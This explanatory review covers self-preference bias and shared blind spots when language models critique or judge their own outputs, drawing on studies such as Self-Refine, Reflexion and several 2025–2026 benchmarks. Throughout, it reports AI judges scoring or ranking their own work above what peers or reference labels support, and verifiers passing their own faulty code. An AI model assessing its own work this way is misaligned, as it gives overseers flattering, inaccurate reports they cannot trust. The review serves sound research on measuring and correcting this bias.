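# Self-preference bias and shared blind spots when language models critique their own outputs

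## How a language model reviews its own work, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that responds to a question or instruction by generating text piece by piece. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, run code or send email and then act on the results. Agents make mistakes, and checking every step by hand would use up much of the time they save. Developers therefore often have the model that produced an answer, plan or piece of code look for errors in it too, which is called self-critique. Its reliability is in doubt because a model may favour its own output more than the quality warrants, known as self-preference bias, and because whatever caused an error may also cause the model to miss it on review.

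### One step of a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to write a function. The model receives the function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the code. The software around the model then sends it a second request to check whether the code matches the description. If the model replies yes, the agent submits the code. If it replies no, the model writes a note on what went wrong, the software adds the note to the next prompt, and the model tries again until a version passes or the attempts run out.

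In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a coding agent with a more reliable check. The model first writes unit tests, short programs that call the function with some input and compare the result with the expected one. The software discards tests that are not valid code, keeps at most six, and runs them. If every test passes, the agent submits its code. The model doesn't decide whether the code passes, but it wrote the expected results, so if it misread the task description, the code and tests can contain the same misreading.

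If the critic accepts faulty code, the loop ends and the agent submits it. Rejecting good code uses up an attempt and may lead the agent to break something that worked, though the agent may also recover. Shinn and colleagues preferred the second kind of mistake, reasoning that the agent can reflect, realize that a test was bad, and leave the code alone.

### Choices, scores and verdicts

A critic is a model used to find errors. It acts as a judge when it chooses the better of two outputs or gives a score, say from 0 to 10, and as a verifier when it accepts or rejects a single output.

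The review format, whether choosing between answers or scoring them, limits what an experiment can show. A judge that keeps choosing its own answer may have written the better one, so its choices are evidence of bias only when compared with an independent measure of quality. Scores raise a different problem, because an agent needs a threshold to act on them. If a judge adds one point to everything it wrote, a higher threshold can correct the bias because the ranking of its outputs stays the same, but no threshold can correct for a judge that adds three points only to its bad work, since bad outputs can then score as high as good ones.

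Accepting or rejecting an output is the review format closest to what an agent does, and the results are easy to count. The counts need a reference label, which is the verdict a study treats as correct. This label may come from a test, an answer key, human raters or a panel of other models. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 60 are right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
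| Correct solutions | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 24 of 40, or 60%. An agent that submits only what the verifier accepts is right in 54 of 78 cases, about 69%. Without any review, it would be right in 60% of cases.

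Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call that difference the verifier gain: the precision of the accepted set minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions. If *p* is the share of correct solutions, *T* the true acceptance rate and *F* the false acceptance rate, then

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Halving *F* in the example to 30% lifts precision to 82%. When *F* equals *T*, precision equals *p* and the review adds nothing, even if the verifier accepts nearly all correct solutions. Lu and colleagues treat the gain as the limit an agent approaches by producing solutions until one passes. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the measured improvement tracked the predicted one more closely at ten attempts than at three.

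Papers sometimes also use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which in the table is 24 of 78, or 31%. *Reflexion* reports this kind of figure. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a similar set. GPT-4 solved about 80% of each set unaided. With the loop, it reached 91% on HumanEval but fell to 77% on MBPP, and Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the wrong programs that passed.

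Verifiers can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), where models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the reverse when 19 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check agents' work. Those programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and about 4% to 21% of invalid ones. The tasks differ too much for the contrast to have one explanation.

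### Message roles and the origin of the text

Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled with a role. The system role usually carries the developer's standing instructions, the user role the request, the assistant role the model's earlier replies, and the tool role the output of programs. Code that a model is asked to review can therefore appear in different places. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compare three arrangements in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In the first, the model writes a patch and rates it in the same reply. In the second, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. The third, the baseline, is a new conversation in which the user's message contains the patch but none of the exchange that produced it.

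A message's role doesn't always show who wrote it, because a developer can fill in an assistant message by hand. A text is on-policy when the critic has just produced it, and off-policy when it comes from elsewhere, even if it appears in the critic's own turn. Tests of critics commonly use fixed collections of text, which are off-policy, whereas an agent reviewing its latest patch works on-policy. The distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Khullar and colleagues point out that once those steps are removed, the remaining text is not exactly what the model produced.

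*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines the self-correction blind spot, in which a model fails to correct an error in its own turn but corrects the same error in the user's turn. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action or text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### Why self-critique looked promising in 2023

The idea spread quickly after Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) showed in *Self-Refine* that it could work with a single model and no extra training. The model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments. The prompt for each rewrite contains all earlier drafts and comments, and the cycle runs at most four times. Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 points on average. On the dialogue task, preference for GPT-4's replies rose from 25% to 75%.

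Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the flat result to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded to its own solutions with "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain rose above five points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers. *Reflexion* contains a similar hint. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try and 68% with the full loop. Without the tests, it had to rely on its own reading of the code and solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked.

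Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the best-known gains from self-correction came from loops that consulted the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. Such a loop never changes a correct answer, and it gives the model another chance to fix a wrong one. They removed the key and asked the models to review their work and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, whereas with the key it had risen to 97.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

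Self-preference alone would not explain these losses, because a model that merely overrated its work would keep its answers and its accuracy would not change. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers, but when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, a failure that can lead them to reject right answers as well as keep wrong ones. They also found that some reported gains from self-correction disappeared once the first prompt stated the task properly. In one *Self-Refine* task, writing a sentence that uses a list of required words, a clearer first prompt led to a score of 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

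In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated the difficulty of finding an error from the difficulty of fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first faulty step in each, if there was one. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, identified the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time.

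For the repair test, PaLM 2 worked on its own solutions. The software cut each one off just before the labelled mistake, had the model rewrite that step until it produced something different, and let it finish. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the puzzle, while at most 11% of the right ones became wrong. Cutting at a random step fixed far fewer wrong answers. The model was never told what the mistake was, so the procedure is closer to a well-aimed second attempt than to a correction. The results still show that the bottleneck is finding errors. The error-finding test is weaker evidence about self-critique, because GPT-4 was reading another model's text. Only PaLM 2 was reviewing its own, and Tyen and colleagues warn that its results are likely to be biased.

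In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024. They found no reliable case in which a model improved its best first answer on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction did work with dependable outside feedback, such as a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on large sets of examples. It also worked on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a list of politicians born in New York can be hard to compile, but each name can be checked separately with a simple question.

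Later findings are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) extended the earlier negative findings to models that were given a reference solution. But in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and found that a range of openly available models corrected them as they continued. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Much of the checking that required a second prompt in 2023 now happens within the first answer, so the early figures are a poor guide to how often a current model errs.

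### Overrating one's work and missing its errors

This history mixes two kinds of failure. A model may rate its own work too highly, or it may miss an error in it. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model may identify a bug in its own code and still give the code eight out of ten. Or it may overlook a false date both in its own essay and in everyone else's, which is a serious defect but not favouritism. GPT-4 failed in this second way when it did not locate PaLM 2's mistakes.

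Self-preference bias and shared blind spots need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a text might remove the bias, but it would not help a critic notice a wrong date if the critic does not know the correct one.

### Five candidate causes

The most direct explanation for favouritism is self-recognition, meaning that the judge can tell its own text from others' and scores it higher. A correlation between recognition and favouritism would be weak evidence for this, since a capable model may be better at recognising text and also write better answers. Stronger evidence would be a preference that changes when a text is made more or less recognisable while its quality stays the same.

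A model could also favour its own output because the text is familiar, without identifying it as its own. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity. If judges simply reward low perplexity, they should favour equally predictable text from any other source just as much.

The text's place in the conversation could itself affect the model's review. Evidence for this would be a verdict that changes when identical words move from the assistant's turn to the user's. This is the only cause that a new session removes by design, since the wording and the model's knowledge and ways of reasoning stay the same.

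When the writer and the critic share a knowledge gap, both lack the same fact. The critic should then miss the error no matter who wrote it or where it appears, and should give the same wrong answer when asked directly. It should catch the error once it has a document containing the fact. Lu and colleagues observe that checking the answer to a factual recall question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it, while a completed Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve.

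Shared reasoning habits are harder to isolate. A model may have learned that a list can be empty, yet leave out that case when it writes a function and overlook it again when it reviews one. Such a habit would produce correlated errors, meaning that separate runs or separate models make the same mistake more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, even when the prompt contains every relevant fact. A critic with this habit should be most likely to miss the errors it makes when solving the problem itself, and a different model will catch them only to the extent that its own habits differ.

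## Experiments in which a model chooses between its own answer and another's

In the usual test for self-preference, a judge model sees a question and two answers, one of them its own, and picks the better one without being told who wrote each. Because the judge's own answer may actually be better, researchers compare its choices with a reference label. More recently, they have also controlled for mistakes the judge would make regardless of who wrote the answer, which removes much of the measured bias.

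### The first observation, in 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could stand in for human raters. They wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and compared how often six models' answers won when humans judged them and when models did. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers.

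Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that the judges were biased towards their own answers, because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the same judges also favoured some other models. They thought a controlled test would be difficult because it would require putting one model's answer into another's style without changing its quality.

Human raters are also an imperfect standard, because people and models can value different things. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will rate its own answers higher than human raters do, even if authorship has no effect. To test for a preference for length, Zheng and colleagues inserted a reworded copy of a list into 23 answers, which made them longer but added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

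A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests another explanation. GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It had written neither answer, so self-preference cannot explain these mistakes. A judge that errs this often on difficult questions will also choose some of its own wrong answers, even if it is not biased towards them.

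### Questions with a known right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed the quality objection in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions whose answers a program can check. Their 11 judges came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma-2 families, and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Names such as Qwen2.5-72B include this count. Each judge compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

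The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge), and MBPP+ (a version of the MBPP Python exercises with more thorough tests). The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across the three datasets. These choices were usually justified. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct 96.6% of the time.

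Qwen2.5-72B judged much less accurately when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, choosing its own in 86% of these comparisons on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Across all comparisons, it chose its own 55% of the time on MATH500 and 52% on MMLU. Chen, Wei and colleagues call choosing one's own wrong answer over a right one harmful self-preference, and found that it tended to increase with a model's ability, though only weakly on MBPP+.

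Both results can hold at once because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 100 cases, exactly one answer is right in each case, and the judge's own answer is right in 90. If it chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 cases and in 8 of the other 10, then 88 of those 96 choices, or about 92%, are correct. It still chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

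Checking answers against a key doesn't control for question difficulty. The few questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard or misleading, so the 86% reflects both blind spots and any preference for the model's own text. Comparing the figure across judges is also risky because each judge gets different questions wrong.

### Open-ended answers and a panel of judges

General requests and translations have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, substituted the combined verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They took 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general requests), WMT19 (German-to-English translation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The judges were Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of different sizes.

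Their bias score is the judge's win rate according to itself minus its win rate according to the panel. It comes from a simple model of how a judge votes:

probability of choosing its own answer = σ(*δ* + *b*).

Here *δ* is how much better the judge's answer is than the opponent's, *b* is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would choose its own answer with probability σ(*δ*), so the score estimates the average of σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*).

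The same bias can produce very different scores. A *b* of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% when the judge's answer is far better (*δ* = 3). A score near zero can therefore mean either that the judge is fair or that the answers differed too much in quality for bias to show. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave itself a win rate of 93.0%, but the panel's rate for it was already 92.4%, which left little room for a higher score.

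The panel prevented some false findings of self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that Qwen overrated itself, but the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, which is higher than Qwen's own figure.

Larger models generally had lower bias scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score fell from 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1% for the 14B version. The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant did not seem to make the bias worse, as Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6% before this training and 0.2% after. Writing style accounted for part of the effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a more attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%.

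Small bias scores are hard to trust because the panel's judgments are only estimates. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 74 of 100 pairs of AlpacaEval answers. They gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 63%, while the panel gave it 66%. A bias score of two or three points is no bigger than that gap in win rates.

Chen, Wang and colleagues' findings on model size seem to contradict those of Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that harmful self-preference rose with model ability. The tasks differ, but much of the conflict comes from how each group measured bias.

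### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the judge's average vote for its own answers minus its true win rate. A vote here is the probability that the judge names an answer as better, averaged over both orders. Let *A* be the true win rate, *L* the average vote for the judge's own answer when it is the better one, and *I* the average vote when it is the worse one. Then

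bias = [*AL* + (1 − *A*)*I*] − *A* = (1 − *A*)*I* − *A*(1 − *L*).

The term (1 − *A*)*I* is unearned credit, the votes for the judge's own worse answers, and *A*(1 − *L*) is unrecognised merit, the votes its better answers should have received but didn't.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge gives it an average vote of 0.9 when it is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its average vote for itself is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so the bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is smaller than the unearned credit, which is the harmful part, because the judge also makes some mistakes against itself.

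The formula also explains the conflict over model size. A strong judge rarely writes the worse answer, so (1 − *A*) is small and its overall bias can stay low even if it almost always picks its own answer when it is worse. A very weak judge can have a large bias without favouring either answer, because if it votes at random, *L* and *I* are both 0.5 and the bias is 0.5 − *A*. With a true win rate of 8%, the bias is 0.42, about the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

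### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

A high *I* means that a judge backs its own worse answers, but it might back other models' worse answers too. Roytburg and colleagues built a control to test this. They keep the question and the opponent's better answer, replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the opponent, and have the same judge vote again. If several models qualify as replacements, they average the votes for them. The preference specific to self is how much more often the judge votes for its own answer than for the replacement.

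In the example, the judge gave its own worse answers an average vote of 0.40. If the replacements receive an average vote of 0.36, only the difference of 0.04 is specific to the judge's own answers. Averaged over all comparisons, that difference is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, or a tenth of the unearned credit.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the experiments of both Chen groups and to two others, one on news summaries and one on disguising who wrote an answer. The tests covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. In their abstract, they report that 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. They also report that 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one.

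The most striking figure in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, needs care because the paper describes it in different ways. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty explains, which matches the conclusion's statement that only 10.4% exceeds the control. In the abstract, it instead describes the results that survived. In the lay summary, it is the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

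The detailed results fit the introduction best. They give the percentage by which the control reduced the measured preference for each judge and dataset. Excluding the news summaries, the unweighted average of these reductions is about 89.6%. This doesn't mean that every judge keeps a tenth of its measured bias, because some judges voted more for the replacements than for their own answers, which counts as a reduction of over 100% and raises the average. The average also gives a result from 20 wrong answers the same weight as one from more than 2,000.

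| Judge | Dataset | Own worse answers | Vote for them (%) | Excess over replacements (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 119 | 33.9 | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4 | −3.8 |
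| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1 | 20.0 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had one of the highest scores under the panel method, shows no preference for its own answers here. It votes at close to 50% for its own and for the replacements, as a judge choosing at random would. The larger Qwen models do show a preference, so the ranking by size reverses. Gemma-2-9B is biased on general requests but not on factual questions, and Llama-3.3-70B is biased on factual questions but not on mathematics. A single bias figure per model would miss this. (The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is lower than the 86% of Chen, Wei and colleagues partly because they counted final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities.)

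Chen, Wei and colleagues had also found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues asked five chat models to reason step by step and got mixed results under the control. Llama-3.3-70B's excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points on MMLU, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.4 to 18.9 on MATH500. These changes are approximate because the number of comparisons differed between conditions.

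Training a model to reason does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base and measured a bias of 4.8% in one trained on reasoning and 2.6% in the ordinary chat version.

### Could the control hide real bias?

Subtracting the votes for replacements would remove real bias if the judge favoured the replacements too, which could happen when they come from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without replacements from the judge's own developer, and the results barely changed.

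A judge may also vote for a wrong answer because it reached the same answer itself, whichever model argues for it. This is a blind spot rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a version that used only replacements with the same wrong answer, so only the reasoning differed.

Averaged over the mathematics, knowledge and coding datasets, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed near 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. These judges preferred their own version of an error to another model's version of it, so agreement with the conclusion cannot fully explain their preference.

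The judge could vote for a replacement because it is a better answer than the judge's own. The control ensures only that both answers lose to the opponent's, and one may lose by much more than the other. On the whole, the replacements came from models about as successful as the judge, with a correlation of 0.85 between their win rates. But the choice of replacement matters for some judges. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B's excess was again 7.9 points, while Qwen2.5-32B's dropped to 3.9 with a standard error just as large.

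Unequal quality is a bigger worry on open-ended tasks. GPT-4's vote for inferior news summaries was about 18 to 23 points higher when another model had written them than when GPT-4 had. The replacement summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better written. If so, the negative result is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 favours itself.

The control can also miss bias when the opponent is weak, because a vote cannot exceed 100%. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of the vote against Mistral-7B, an excess of only 4.9 points over the replacements. The replacements already drew about 95%, so even a strong bias could have added little. Against GPT-4o, Qwen's own wrong answers drew only 40.6% of the vote, but the excess was 23.0 points.

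Some results were not significant because the samples were small. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 had a *p*-value of 0.051, but it was based on 29 wrong answers, which are too few to conclude that the judge was fair.

Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about as uncertain over their own worse answers as over the replacements, and took this as a sign that difficulty drives the votes. This is weak evidence against bias, because they measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is the same for a 60–40 vote in favour of an answer as for a 60–40 vote against it.

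The control has therefore probably understated the bias of some strong judges, but it correctly showed that the small models' high scores came mostly from poor judgement. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

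The votes that the control subtracts still harm an agent. The judge in the example backs its own worse answer with a probability of 0.40, and removing all its favouritism would lower that only to 0.36. Preventing the remaining mistakes requires a better judge, or at least one that doesn't fail on the same questions as the agent.

### Choosing between résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) applied the same kind of test to job applications. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new summary paragraph for every résumé, and the judge chose between two summaries of the same candidate. After a statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% against human writing. The figure is a difference between two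 probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The preference was much weaker between models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama-3.3-70B's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human ratings as the standard of quality, no judge significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's. Much of the 82% may therefore be a preference for machine-written text in general. Having GPT-4o compare the human summaries with DeepSeek-V3's would test this directly, using the same idea as the replacement control.

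Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring rounds in which a judge picked four résumés out of ten. The ten came from five candidates, each appearing once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. Applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The pools contained no summaries by other models, so the simulation cannot show whether applicants need the employer's model to gain this advantage or whether any capable model would do.

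Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text lowered its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models as judges and taking a majority vote lowered it to 30%. Two extra judges voting at random would lower it to about 41%, so most of that improvement could come from noise rather than fairer judgement.

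## Scores a model gives its own work compared with other judges' scores

Researchers can also measure self-preference by having several models score the same text. Suppose a model gives its own essay 8 out of 10 and three other models give it 7. All four judged the same essay, so its quality cannot explain the difference, but the first model may score every essay generously. Its scores for other models' essays show whether it does. Studies from 2026 have collected such scores for groups of up to eleven models. Most judges scored their own work higher than the other judges did, and several favoured other models from the same developer almost as much.

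### Subtracting strictness and quality

In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), K-Dense, a company that offers an AI agent for scientists, gave nine models 178 requests from its own users. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max served as judges, opening the files each model had produced and scoring the work from 0 to 10. Sol and Grok were also among the nine models tested, so each scored its own work, with the names hidden.

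Let *S* be a judge's average score and *P* the average score from its peers. Then

excess = [*S*(own work) − *S*(others' work)] − [*P*(own work) − *P*(others' work)],

where "own work" always means the work of the judge in question. Suppose judge A gives itself 7 and the other models 5, a gap of 2 points. Its peers give A 6 and the others 5.5, so they agree that A's work is better, but only by 0.5. The excess is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If A raised all its scores by a point, its gap would stay the same. If A's work improved by a point, its own score and its peers' score would both rise, and the change would cancel out.

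| Average score | Sol as judge | Grok as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on its own work | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Judge on others' work | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| Peers on the judge's work | 8.10 | 6.80 |
| Peers on others' work | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Excess | +0.83 | +0.11 |

Sol scored its own work slightly lower than the other judges did, but it scored the other models' work a full point lower than they did, so it was much stricter with them than with itself. This put Sol first when the scores were averaged over all three judges, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 8.04 to 7.61. Grok and Qwen each put Opus slightly ahead of Sol, giving Opus 8.15 and 8.29, while Sol gave it 6.40.

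A judge's peers can be biased too. Grok's peers include Sol, which marked Grok's work down and its own up, and both tendencies make Grok's excess look larger. When the only peer is Qwen3.8-Max, which had no work of its own in the comparison, the published averages give an excess of +0.80 for Sol and −0.06 for Grok. The small positive excess Grok shows when Sol is included may therefore not be self-preference.

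The formula also assumes that a strict judge lowers every score by the same amount, but scores cannot fall below zero, so there is less room to mark down poor work. Sol scored the four stronger models from other developers 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than its peers did, but the three weakest only 0.4 to 0.8 points lower. Including the weak models therefore understates Sol's strictness, and Brueckner and colleagues note that this pulls the estimate towards zero. Sol's excess is about 1.3 points when measured against only the four stronger models.

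### Eleven models judging one another

*COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used eleven openly available vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as both authors and judges. The models produced 158,400 conversations, and all eleven judged each final answer against a reference answer. The result is an 11 by 11 table of acceptance rates, one for each pairing of judge and author.

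A judge's excess is the score it gives an author's work, minus the judge's average over all authors and the author's average over all judges, plus the overall average. Suppose a model accepts 60% of all answers when it acts as judge, all judges together accept 50% of that model's own answers, and the overall acceptance rate is 55%. The model's expected acceptance rate for its own answers is 60 + 50 − 55 = 55%. If it accepts 58% of them, the excess is 3 points.

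The remainder was positive for all eleven models and averaged 2.6 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest and weakest model. Without that model, the average is about 1.6. The K-Bench formula would give slightly larger values, because here each average includes the model's score for itself. When the same *n* models are the judges and the authors, the K-Bench excess is (*n*/(*n* − 1))² times the remainder, so the average would be about 3.1 points instead of 2.6.

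A model can produce a positive remainder without favouring itself. A weak judge may ignore the reference answer and accept any answer that matches its own. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this blind spot with identical wrong answers. It could explain why the weakest model had the largest remainder, but average scores alone are not enough to distinguish it from favouritism.

The judges' differences in strictness were much larger than their self-preference. The most lenient of the eleven judges accepted 72% of all answers and the strictest 40%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, also found large differences on a test of how well models follow instructions, where changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the models' ranking.

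Self-preference can exist even when judges largely agree on a ranking. The K-Bench judges agreed closely on the order of the nine models (0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the top two switched places under Sol's scores.

A model can also gain an advantage before judging starts, and the excess formula will not detect it. In the part of *COMPLEXIF* that uses written marking criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and the criteria. Xu, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks for which Opus had produced at least one fully satisfactory response. Opus ranked first. If that selection helped it, every judge's score for Opus would rise, and the formula would count the rise as better work.

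### Ranking medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst, again without seeing the models' names. Ranking avoids differences in how judges use a scoring scale, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

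The study's main measure is the average rank the seven other judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the author's rank bias is +2 places. The study also reports the author's score for its answer minus the other judges' average score, without correcting for differences in how strict the judges are.

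| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. For several of them, the score differences don't suggest the same preference. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A strict judge can mark down its own answers and mark down competing answers even more, as Sol did in K-Bench.

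Rank bias has a limit because no answer can rise above first place. The other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and its bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum. Sol could raise its own answers further, because the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth on average, and it placed them between first and second. Opus's smaller bias is therefore poor evidence that it is fairer than Sol.

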